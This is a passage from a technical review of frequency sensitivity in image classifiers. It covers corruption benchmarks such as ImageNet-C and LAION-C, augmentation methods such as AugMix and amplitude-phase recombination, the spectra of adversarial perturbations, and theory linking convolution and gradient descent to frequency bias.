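Adversarial training raises average accuracy by four points but has a worse mCE than standard training, because mCE here divides the error rate on each corruption by the standard-trained network's error rate. On impulse noise, adversarial training cuts the error rate from 46% to 31%, a ratio of 0.68. On brightness, it raises the error rate from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6. When these ratios are averaged, the loss on brightness outweighs the gain on impulse noise, even though the gain covers nearly twice as many images. These scores are not comparable with those for ImageNet-C, which use AlexNet as the reference.

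*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training lowers accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with contrast corruption at the highest severity, and from 76.6% to 44.2% on images with fog at that severity. The contrast figures are often quoted as an example of the trade, sometimes mistakenly as figures for fog.

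The two papers' averages for standard training also differ on several corruptions, most of all on contrast, where the network of Ford and colleagues scores 92%, ten points more than Yin's. The adversarially trained networks both score 77% on contrast, so adversarial training lowers accuracy by 15 points in Ford's comparison and 5 in Yin's. The 5-point drop is smaller than the drop on clean images. The loss in fog is more consistent, at 17 or 18 points in both papers.

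### A frequency scale for corruptions

To see whether frequency explains the pattern, Yin and colleagues took the difference between each corrupted image C(X) and its original X, and computed the share of that difference's energy that survives a high-pass filter H:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

They averaged this share over all validation images and severities. By their definition, the filter keeps a 27-by-27 square of coefficients around the highest frequency, which covers waves with at least 3 cycles along both axes. The square contains 729 of the 1,024 coefficients, so noise that is independent at each pixel has a share of about 71%. "High-frequency" is a loose label here, because the filter includes waves of only 3 cycles per image and excludes fine stripes that run parallel to an edge.

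They then plotted the change in accuracy from standard training against each corruption's share of high-frequency energy, and fitted a line for each training method. Noise augmentation and adversarial training raised accuracy on corruptions with a high share and lowered it on those with a low share, such as fog and contrast. Putting a low-pass filter in front of the network had a similar effect. AutoAugment improved accuracy across nearly the whole range of shares. The trade-off also appeared on ImageNet, where noise augmentation raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered it in fog from 57% to 47%.

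The fitted lines describe a tendency with many exceptions. For example, the scale puts noise and blur close together because both mostly change fine detail, but noise augmentation on CIFAR-10-C improved performance on frosted-glass blur by 24 points and reduced it on motion blur by about 4.

There is also a complication in ImageNet-C itself, because Hendrycks and Dietterich released the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3, another convolutional network, both on those files and on the same corruptions computed afresh without compression. These are its average accuracies with and without noise augmentation:

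| Corruption | Uncompressed, standard | Uncompressed, noise-augmented | Released files, standard | Released files, noise-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40% | 68% | 37% | 40% |
| Fog | 60% | 54% | 52% | 52% |
| Contrast | 45% | 39% | 36% | 36% |

JPEG compression that a person can hardly see removes most of the gain on noise and nearly all of the loss on fog and contrast. The network seems more likely to have learned the particular statistics of independent pixel noise, which compression changes, than to have simply learned to ignore high frequencies, in which case compressing the noise should make little difference.

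Low contrast also fits the frequency scale awkwardly. Lowering the contrast of an image X multiplies each pixel's deviation from the image mean m by a factor a below 1, so the difference from the original is −(1 − a)(X − m). This difference has the same 1/f spectrum as the image, so the scale counts low contrast as a low-frequency corruption. But lowering contrast weakens every nonzero frequency, high or low, in the same proportion.

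This suggests another explanation for the losses. Training on noise may teach a network to disregard faint variation, and at low contrast all variation is faint. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, average accuracy on the contrast corruption falls from 92% without noise in training to 59% with noise of up to 0.1 and 42% with noise of up to 0.4. These results fit this explanation, but they would equally fit a growing reliance on low frequencies.

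### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should help against low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise". They measured how strongly the fog corruption changes an image at each frequency, then generated random noise with the same typical strength at every one of them. A network trained on images with this noise did worse in real fog than a standard-trained network at every severity:

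| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

A heat map showed that the training had, as intended, made the same network more robust to single low-frequency waves, but this robustness did not transfer to fog.

Yin and colleagues suggest that this happens because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. A network can therefore learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss, but ignoring low ones would remove much of the information it needs. That would explain why training on low-frequency noise helps less than training on pixel noise, but it explains a fall of 28 points less convincingly.

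The other difficulty is that a magnitude spectrum omits most of fog's structure. In fog noise, the strength of each wave is random and independent of the other waves and of the image. The benchmark's fog is a cloud pattern whose waves line up to form billows, and it obscures the object behind it.

Reducing the contrast of the two-coefficient image to 30% shrinks its coefficients from 4 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.06. Both keep their signs, so a classifier that depends only on the signs gives the same answer. The coefficients have changed by 2.8 and 0.14, and random noise with those standard deviations would flip each sign about 8% of the time. Training against such noise favours a network that responds only to strong signals, and that network will miss the weak but undistorted signals in a low-contrast image.

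Maiya and colleagues dispute a general claim they attribute to Yin, that training on low-frequency perturbations does not make a network robust at those frequencies. They adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet with perturbations confined to one frequency band at a time. The networks withstood attacks in the band they had trained on, even when it was the lowest.

The two results are compatible. Yin's network also became more robust to added low-frequency waves, but it failed to handle fog. Maiya and colleagues tested small added perturbations, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on the other datasets. A network can evidently learn robustness to perturbations added at any frequency, but that robustness does not carry over to every corruption whose energy is at that frequency.

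### Why errors in noise imply adversarial examples

Adversarial training improves accuracy in noise, and training on noise gives some protection against attacks. Ford and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because both depend on how close an image is to the region where the model errs. For a linear classifier the relation is exact. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ makes the classifier get an image wrong with probability μ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

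d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which is negative when μ is below one half. In the two-coefficient example, noise of 0.2 flips the high-frequency coefficient about 16% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.16) is about −1, so the formula gives a distance of 0.2, which is indeed that coefficient's margin.

In an image with many pixel values, a classifier can get most noisy copies right and still have an error much closer to the original image. Suppose a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image when σ is 0.1. Its nearest error is then 0.23 from the original. A typical noisy copy is about 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5 away, since the image has 3,072 values, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer.

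Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the linear prediction still holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the error rate reached 1% and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images fell close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, noise of 0.08 caused a panda to be classified as a poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

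The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that, for any model, at least half of an image's noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate on those copies. Errors close to noisy images therefore follow from the error rate alone. Errors close to clean images follow only if the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, which has to be tested empirically. Robustness to small perturbations also does not guarantee robustness to noise. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resists small perturbations, but its accuracy under noise of 0.3 is 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

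Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing proposed defences on noise. Several defences that other researchers had already found ineffective also did not improve performance on noise.

The argument doesn't involve frequency. Independent pixel noise is equally strong at every frequency, so the error rate under it constrains the distance to the nearest error but not what that error looks like. The argument explains why noise and adversarial robustness improved together, but not why the networks that improved on both got worse on fog.

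### Augmentation with more variety

The trade might come from training on a single narrow kind of disturbance. Yin and colleagues instead trained on all the corruptions they could implement except one, then tested on that one. Accuracy was 91% on held-out fog, 90% on contrast and 90% on impulse noise, compared with 90%, 82% and 54% under standard training. The test is a little lenient because the training mix often included a corruption similar to the held-out one, such as shot noise when impulse noise was held out. AutoAugment is better evidence because its designers chose the transformations for clean accuracy, yet it still improved on standard training for every CIFAR-10-C corruption except pixelation.

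In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) vary the training images by passing each one through three random chains of simple transformations, such as rotation, then blending the results with each other and with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network if its outputs for the original and two such blends differ. The method excludes transformations that overlap with the benchmark, as well as all noise and blur.

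With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, and clean error also fell slightly. Corruption error dropped from about 80 to 66 on the three kinds of noise, from 79 to 58 on contrast and from 75 to 67 on fog. These improvements are at both ends of Yin's frequency scale, so the images do not force a network to trade one kind of robustness for the other. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet's error rate was 26.9% with standard training, 17.0% with random chains alone, 13.1% when blending was added and 11.2% when the extra loss term was also added.

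Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* that convolutional networks depend too much on the amplitude of each wave in an image's Fourier transform, which is its strength, and too little on its phase, which is its position. They show a picture that combines the phases of a revolver image with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image. People see a revolver, but the network classifies it as a jigsaw puzzle. Their augmentation makes such hybrids from pairs of training images and labels each one according to the image that supplied the phases.

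Swapping amplitudes between images lowered a ResNet-50's corruption error from 75 to 55 on fog and from 79 to 58 on contrast. Adding a version that recombines two altered copies of the same image lowered fog error to 49 and mean corruption error (mCE) to 65.0, while clean error rose by half a point. These results are much better than the fog-noise result. Both fog noise and the swap change the amplitudes, but the swap preserves the phases, and with them the outlines.

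Chen and colleagues explain the gains by saying that corruptions change amplitude much more than phase. This is true of contrast changes, which leave the phases alone, but not of noise. In the earlier example of a 32-by-32 channel with a 1/f² spectrum, the wave at 15 cycles has a norm of about 0.13. Pixel noise of standard deviation 0.1 adds a wave of about 0.14 at the same frequency with a random phase, which leaves hardly any of the original phase.

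The swap might help in fog simply because it shows the network the same object at many contrast levels during training. By Parseval's theorem, an image's contrast, measured as the standard deviation of its pixels, depends only on its amplitudes, so each hybrid takes its contrast from the other image. Holding contrast fixed while swapping the rest of the amplitude spectrum would show how much of the gain comes from phase.

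Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, train on the kind of wave that heat maps use. Their method, Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation, adds one wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel. Because the waves look unnatural enough to disrupt batch normalisation, the method keeps separate normalisation statistics for images with and without them.

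For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the method lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 68.0 and raised clean accuracy by about a point. It also lowered the mCE from 76.1 to 69.8 on a benchmark of corruptions that take account of a scene's three-dimensional geometry. For a ResNet-18, the waves lowered the mCE from 84.7 to 81.0 with separate normalisation statistics, but without them the mCE fell only to 84.4 and clean accuracy dropped by two points. Some of the trade-off between clean and corrupted images thus seems to come from using one set of normalisation statistics for both.

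These methods are hard to rank by their published scores. The standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 80.6 in Chen and colleagues and in Hendrycks and colleagues, but 76.7 in Vaish and colleagues. Vaish and colleagues also report 72.7 for amplitude-phase recombination, while its inventors reported 65.0. The methods combine well. Adding waves to PRIME, which applies random visual transformations, lowered the mCE from 64.9 to 59.2.

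### Models that have already seen the corruptions

ImageNet-C is meant to test models on corruptions they did not see in training. It was fair to assume they had not seen them when networks trained on ImageNet alone, but many current models train on huge collections of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures in one such collection, LAION-400M. They conclude that ImageNet-C no longer tests how these models handle unfamiliar corruptions. Large models' accuracy on it now falls only slightly as severity increases.

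Their replacement has six artificial distortions that are rare on the web. They rebuild the image from small tiles of other pictures, shift strips of it sideways, redraw it in short vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes or with patches from other images, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. The task has 16 broad classes. They tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose chatbots and 19 people:

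| | All six distortions | Tiles of other pictures | Luminance checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 20% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 43% | 80% |
| EVA-02 Large, pretrained on 38 million images | 67% | 54% | 94% |
| EVA Giant, pretrained on 30 million images | 68% | 49% | 97% |
| Average person | 47% | 51% | 53% |
| Best person | 55% | 58% | 63% |

The best models beat the best person overall, even on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. They made different mistakes from people, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that the models often use the background still visible around a covered object.

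The tile distortion comes closest to testing spatial frequency. Each tile roughly matches the average colour of the region it replaces, so the image keeps its coarse variation, while all the fine detail comes from other pictures. The best person still did slightly better on it than the best model. But a model can handle misleading fine detail without being able to handle fine detail obscured by noise, and vice versa.

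For the frequency account, the main consequence of web-scale training is that results on the older benchmarks are harder to interpret. If a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs does well in noise and badly in fog, its frequency preferences are a plausible explanation. But a web-scale model that does well in both may simply have trained on noisy and foggy pictures.

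## The frequency content of adversarial perturbations

A common corruption has a characteristic spectrum, but an adversary can adapt each perturbation's spectrum to the model under attack. Some researchers let an attack change any frequency and measure how the perturbation's energy is distributed across frequencies. Others restrict the attack to one frequency band and measure how often it succeeds. Much of the disagreement over whether adversarial perturbations are "high-frequency" comes from conflating these two measurements.

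A linear classifier can be vulnerable at low frequencies even when the most damaging perturbation is mostly high-frequency. Suppose its weights have an ℓ2 norm of 3 on low frequencies and 4 on high ones. Within an ℓ2 budget ε, the most damaging perturbation is proportional to the weights, so 36% of its energy is at low frequencies and 64% at high ones, and it lowers the score by 5ε. The best attack using only low frequencies lowers the score by 3ε, and the best using only high frequencies lowers it by 4ε. All three attacks therefore succeed on an image whose score is 2ε above the decision threshold.

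### Where unrestricted attacks put their energy

Yin and colleagues attacked every test image and averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the perturbations that succeeded. The average was roughly the same at every frequency for the standard-trained network, while for the adversarially trained network it was concentrated at low frequencies, much like the spectrum of a natural image. They call the flat spectrum high-frequency only relative to natural images, as they do with pixel noise.

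Excluding the constant component, waves of up to 4 cycles along each axis have about 62% of the energy in a 32-by-32 channel whose power follows the 1/f² law typical of photographs. In a flat spectrum they have only 8%, because they account for 80 of the 1,023 coefficients. A perturbation with a flat spectrum therefore has most of its energy in fine detail, even though no single fast wave has more energy than a slow one.

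Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found a similar contrast in recent networks when they analysed attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies than a standard-trained one, and so was a linear classifier built on the internal features of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. That classifier withstood small perturbations better than the standard-trained network, but it still needed robust training to compete at larger budgets, so a low-frequency attack spectrum does not guarantee robustness.

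Yin and colleagues also warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined, because they depend on how the adversary constructs the perturbations. They say that ignoring this has led to many false claims about detecting attacks. Their heat maps had shown that the standard-trained network was fragile at almost every frequency, so they expected a search confined to low frequencies to find errors easily too.

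### How taking signs adds fine detail

To a first approximation, the loss rises most under an ℓ∞ budget of ε if every pixel value changes by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Attacks under this budget therefore usually keep only the signs of the gradient, which changes the gradient's spectrum.

Suppose the gradient along a row of eight pixels is a single smooth wave, with values 0.38, 0.92, 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92, −0.92, −0.38 and all of its energy at one cycle. A perturbation built from the gradient's signs is 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, which has about 85% of its energy at one cycle and 15% at three. The perturbation therefore contains a faster wave that the model did not respond to. More generally, if the gradient's values follow a bell curve, about 64% of the energy in the signs has the same spectrum as the gradient, and the rest typically spreads over a wider range of frequencies.

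An ℓ2 attack avoids this problem because its steps are proportional to the gradient. Maiya and colleagues note that their ℓ∞ perturbations, unlike their ℓ2 ones, are not strictly confined to the intended band, but they kept the sign step so that their method would work with a standard suite of attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, show the leakage in the spectra of attacks aimed at 15 to 30 and at 90 to 105 cycles per image. They also built a version that fixes the average pixel change rather than the largest. Its perturbations stay within the band, but the low-frequency ones are easier to see.

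If Yin and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget, as is common for the attack they chose, the sign step may have made the spectrum of the standard-trained network's perturbations flatter than that of its gradient. But this is unlikely to explain the difference between their two networks, because the same procedure gave a low-frequency spectrum after adversarial training. The same caution applies to other estimates of frequency reliance based on attack spectra, such as those Shao and colleagues made for brain-aligned networks.

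### A wavelet study and the order of its bands

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, used wavelet packets instead of Fourier waves. These split an image into a low-frequency and a high-frequency half, keep every second value of each, then split both halves again. Three rounds produce eight bands. For each band, they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked image, where 1 means the band differs at most in overall strength. They averaged the results over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, several networks and two sign-based attacks.

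As expected, the first split gave a similarity of 0.999 in the low-frequency half and 0.783 in the high-frequency half. After further splits, the least similar bands were not the ones the paper labels as highest in frequency, which it describes as counterintuitive. The abstract places the main disturbance in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands, but the conclusion places it in the lower-frequency parts of high-frequency bands.

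The way wavelet packets order frequencies offers a simpler explanation. Keeping every second value of a high band reverses the order of the frequencies in it. For example, the fastest possible alternation, +1, −1, +1, −1, becomes +1, +1, which is constant, so the next split assigns it to the low half. If each of the paper's band labels lists the splits from first to last, correcting for this reversal puts the bands in the following order:

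| Band, from lowest to highest frequency | Average similarity of clean and attacked images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 |
| 2 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 0.939 |
| 4 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.851 |
| 6 | 0.770 |
| 7 | 0.692 |
| 8 | 0.647 |

In the corrected series, the similarity falls at every step, and the band that seemed out of place is the highest in frequency. The paper's text describes a different order of splits, but that order is unlikely because it would make some bands less similar than either of their halves. The corrected series agrees with Yin's finding, but a flat perturbation would also produce falling similarity, because the image's content gets weaker as frequency rises.

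Another experiment in the same paper shows why this is weak evidence about which frequency bands attacks can exploit. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues ran a search-based attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, restricting it to one band at a time. It succeeded on 95.5% of images in the lowest-frequency band and on 63.7% in the band with the lowest similarity in the table. The low-frequency perturbations were also smaller, with an average ℓ2 norm of 1.79 compared with 2.20. Both averages are several times the budget of 0.5 that many CIFAR-10 studies use, so the experiment does not show which band is more vulnerable under a tight budget.

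### Attacks confined to one band

Zhang, Luo and colleagues attacked a standard-trained MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, one ring of frequencies at a time. The network's accuracy on unmodified ImageNet images was 73.2%. The middle column gives each ring's approximate share of the coefficients in a 224-by-224 image.

| Attacked band, cycles per image | Share of coefficients | Accuracy under attack |
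|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 1.4% | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 30–45 | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| 45–60 | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| 60–75 | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| 75–90 | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| 90–105 | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| 105–120 | 17.4% | 6.8% |
| 120–159 | 13.5% | 16.6% |

The network is vulnerable in every band. The lowest ring looks somewhat safer, but it also has the fewest coefficients for the attack to change. When the attack could change every coefficient from 0 to 25 cycles, about 3.9% of the total, accuracy fell to 5.0%, almost the same as the 4.8% for the similarly sized ring from 15 to 30 cycles.

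These attacks applied the sign function after filtering, so some of the damage attributed to low bands may come from energy that leaked into higher ones. The table is good evidence that attacks can start from any band, but weaker evidence that low-frequency content alone causes the damage.

### Low-frequency perturbations against defended networks

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, controlled better for band size and leakage. Earlier work had found that attacks limited to low frequencies could be unusually effective, but the advantage might have come from searching fewer dimensions. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared masks that kept equal numbers of cosine coefficients from the low, middle, high or random parts of the spectrum. They applied the masks to the perturbation itself.

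Their main mask kept the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies along each axis, or 18.3% of the coefficients. Cosine frequencies increase in half-cycle steps, so these "low" frequencies reach about 64 cycles per image, four times the highest frequency a CIFAR-10 image can hold. The high-frequency mask kept the same number of coefficients, all above about 135 cycles along at least one axis.

The targets included the four leading defences from a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Each defence altered the image, for example by removing noise, resizing it at random or smoothing it, before passing it to a group of classifiers. Sharma and colleagues put each of these preprocessing steps in front of the same adversarially trained network. They ran their attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, mostly with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 brightness steps out of 255.

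Low-frequency perturbations were more effective than those from the other three masks, so a smaller search space alone does not explain their advantage. Against the defended networks, they succeeded far more often than unrestricted perturbations. The winning defence's denoising step gave no protection against them. The defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as an undefended network.

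However, restricting the attack to low frequencies gave no advantage against undefended networks, and made it less successful when the attacker had full access to the network. The experiment therefore shows that these defences worked mainly against attacks that used higher frequencies, not that low frequencies are generally the weakest point of image classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues leave open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is inherently difficult or whether adversarial training had rarely produced such perturbations. Later experiments by Maiya and colleagues favour the second explanation, since networks trained on low-frequency attacks learned to withstand them.

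On CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations had no advantage, even against an adversarially trained network. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps, and the network misclassified 12.9% of unmodified images.

| Coefficients the attack could change, per colour channel | Highest frequency along each axis | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 15.5 cycles | 54.6% |
| 576 | 11.5 cycles | 48.1% |
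| 256 | 7.5 cycles | 46.4% |
| 64 | 3.5 cycles | 37.0% |
| 16 | 1.5 cycles | 26.5% |

Their explanation is that such small images lack a rich enough range of frequencies. This seems reasonable, since their narrowest ImageNet mask, with 32 frequencies along each axis, covers about as many cycles per image as all of CIFAR-10. Perturbing only the 16 lowest-frequency coefficients, under 2% of the total, still raised the error rate from 12.9% to 26.5%.

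Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can see their low-frequency perturbations at a budget of 16 steps, although the objects remain easy to recognise. A smooth patch that is 16 steps too bright stands out more than pixel-by-pixel variation of the same size. They conclude that a small ℓ∞ norm does not guarantee that a change is invisible, and suggest that a model might resist invisible perturbations by relying on low frequencies. Visibility also depends on the budget. Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures imperceptible at 4 steps.

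### The dataset and the model

Maiya and colleagues argue that researchers came to see adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise because they assumed that changes people cannot see must be high-frequency, and because they ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10. In the gradient measurements described earlier, models were sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but to low and middle frequencies on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

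Maiya and colleagues also attacked networks at each of 64 cosine frequencies separately. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were the most successful against standard-trained networks, and low-frequency attacks were the most successful against adversarially trained networks. On the two larger datasets, both kinds of network showed much the same pattern across frequencies, and adversarial training improved robustness at every frequency. The sign step could have blurred these single-frequency results. It affects the gradient measurements less because they record the gradient itself. Those measurements looked similar with ℓ2 attacks or a different network, VGG-16.

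*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that Maiya and colleagues oversimplify when they conclude that the frequencies of adversarial examples "are simply dataset dependent". It compares three ResNet-18 networks on each dataset: one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and one trained on low-pass images. For CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter kept a 16-by-16 square of coefficients, which represent waves of up to about 8 cycles along each axis.

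The three networks were tested on the same images with the same attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps, but the average spectra of the perturbations differed clearly. For the network trained on low-pass images, the energy was concentrated at low frequencies, and on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet the spectrum had a square outline like that of the training filter. The perturbations thus matched the network's frequency bias. The attack also reduced that network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.03% to 0.05%, which matters for defences that filter the input.

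In the same paper's band-splitting test, the high-frequency part of a perturbation does more damage to the standard-trained network on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part does more on CIFAR-100. Images in the two datasets are the same size, so resolution cannot explain all the differences between datasets. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class, and either difference could change which details a network learns to use.

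The dataset and the model can both help explain the frequency content of adversarial perturbations. Under ordinary training, the dataset largely determines which frequencies a network learns to use, and the attack exploits them. A different training method can change those frequencies on the same dataset, as Yin had already shown with an adversarially trained network.

### Which frequencies change the answer

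An attack can succeed in any frequency band and still damage some features more than others. Zhang, Luo and colleagues studied images that networks can classify from low frequencies alone. Such images are common in some categories. MobileNetV3-Large classified more than 70% of images correctly in 115 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes using only frequencies up to 30 cycles per image.

When these images were attacked, the networks could still classify them correctly from their low frequencies, but misclassified them as higher frequencies were added back. Attacks on low bands disturbed the networks' response to features at all frequencies, while attacks on high bands hardly affected their response to low-frequency features. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that low-frequency features are more stable, but that disturbed high-frequency features dominate the final decision.

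They see fine detail dominate in unattacked pictures too. A network given only low frequencies assigned images from several similar classes, including different kinds of spider, to the same class. As finer detail was added, its predictions gradually became correct. Fine detail is evidently predictive in these cases, and the network's predictions are often correct when fine detail overrides coarse structure.

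This is some of the best support for the idea that high-frequency features are especially fragile, but the attacks were designed to fool a network that sees the complete image, so they were not aimed at what remains after filtering. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained a network only on frequencies up to 15 cycles and attacked that band, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 0.3%. The low-frequency features were stable only when the attack could fool the network more easily by changing other frequencies.

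### Vision-language models

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran band-limited attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answers written questions about images. They used 400 multiple-choice examples from the SEED-Bench benchmark and an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps.

| Frequencies the attack could change | Attack success | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
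| All | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low band | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High band | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The low- and high-band success rates differ by only 13 examples out of 400. Leakage from the sign step probably doesn't explain this small gap, because Wani and colleagues filtered the perturbation after taking signs, and the bands remained distinct in its measured spectrum. They conclude that the model is sensitive across the spectrum and does not depend mainly on low frequencies.

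The success rates probably overstate the effect of the attack. Random noise changed about half of the model's answers, whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or spread across the spectrum. This instability is surprising, since the same model changed only about 6% of its answers in the paper's main tests when the image was shifted slightly. Because random noise changed half the answers and every attack changed about 95%, a real difference between the bands would also be hard to detect in this test.

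## Theoretical explanations of frequency sensitivity

Networks differ in the frequencies they respond to, and measurements alone don't explain why. Some explanations start from the mathematics of convolution, others from the training images or from which of the possible solutions training reaches. Most of the proofs cover linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps between layers, so experiments are needed to test how far the results extend to networks used in practice.

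### Convolution treats each frequency separately

A convolutional layer slides a filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1), applied to a row of pixels whose ends join in a circle, outputs twice each pixel's value minus the values of its two neighbours. The row 10, 12, 10, 12 becomes −4, 4, −4, 4. The filter has removed the row's constant part, 11, and multiplied its alternating part, −1, 1, −1, 1, by four.

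Every wave behaves like this. Shifting a wave sideways changes only its position, so a weighted sum of shifted copies is the same wave with a new strength and position. In a row of N pixels, this filter multiplies a wave of k cycles by 2 − 2cos(2πk/N). For eight pixels, the multipliers, or gains, are:

| Cycles across the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (−1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0.59 | 2 | 3.41 | 4 |
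| The same filter applied twice | 0 | 0.34 | 4 | 11.7 | 16 |
| Filter (1, 2, 1) | 4 | 3.41 | 2 | 0.59 | 0 |

Stacking convolutional layers multiplies their gains at each frequency, so depth can turn a mild preference for certain frequencies into a strong one. But a short filter need not favor high frequencies. The filter (1, 2, 1), for example, favors low ones. Convolution therefore explains why frequencies can be analyzed separately, but it doesn't explain why a network should be sensitive to high ones.

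Tsuzuku and Sato proved more generally that, for a stack of convolutional layers without nonlinear steps and images that wrap around at the borders, the most amplified input pattern can always be a single Fourier wave, with some weighting of the colour channels. This also holds with a skip connection, which adds the stack's input to its output, and with normalisation layers at test time. The result weakens if a layer moves its filter more than one pixel at a time. In a 32-pixel row, for example, waves of 3 and 13 cycles look identical at every second pixel, so the most amplified pattern may combine coarse and fine detail.

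The proofs do not cover max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that max pooling mixes frequencies and may explain why two of their architectures were less sensitive to single waves. They also examined fixed perturbations that other researchers had optimised to fool ImageNet networks on many images. The spectra of these perturbations resembled the networks' maps of single-wave sensitivity, although nothing in their construction favoured waves.

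However, the propositions describe how much an input disturbs the network's internal features, not how much it changes the answer. A final layer combines the features into a score for each class, and in a linear network this score is a weighted sum of pixels. The change that affects the score most is proportional to these weights. The weights can form any pattern, so whether this change resembles a few waves depends on which weights training finds.

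### Training favours few frequencies

Many different weightings can classify a training set perfectly. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, worked out which one gradient descent, the standard training procedure, approaches in a two-class problem. In a fully connected linear network, where every unit receives every input, training approaches the weights β with the smallest ℓ2 norm that still give each training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. These weights have the largest possible ℓ2 margin, whatever the network's depth. In a linear convolutional network with L layers, training instead favours weights with a small value of

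(Σ |β̂(k)|^(2/L))^(L/2)

where β̂(k) is the Fourier coefficient of the weights at frequency k. For two layers this is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Such penalties favour solutions in which most coefficients are zero, increasingly so with depth.

Suppose two frequency coefficients, of sizes 4 and 3, always have the same sign as the label. The fully connected network ends with weights in the proportion 0.16 to 0.12 and a margin of 5. The two-layer convolutional network puts a weight of 0.25 on the stronger coefficient and none on the other, for a margin of 4. It uses fewer frequencies but is somewhat less robust. In photographs the stronger coefficient is usually the lower-frequency one, so a bias toward few frequencies does not by itself produce sensitivity to fine detail.

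The theorem assumes that a linear classifier can separate the data, that the filters are as wide as the image, and that training drives the loss to zero while the direction of the weights converges. For networks with more than two layers, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that training approaches a stationary point of the problem, which need not be the best solution.

An experiment in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju et al., 2020) supports the main idea. The researchers added a faint class-specific signal to about 10% of the Fourier coefficients of every CIFAR-10 training and test image. Accuracy rose from 41% to 45% in a fully connected linear network, but from 42% to 80% in a convolutional one with image-wide filters. Both networks can represent exactly the same classifiers, so the difference must come from training.

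### Short filters and fine detail

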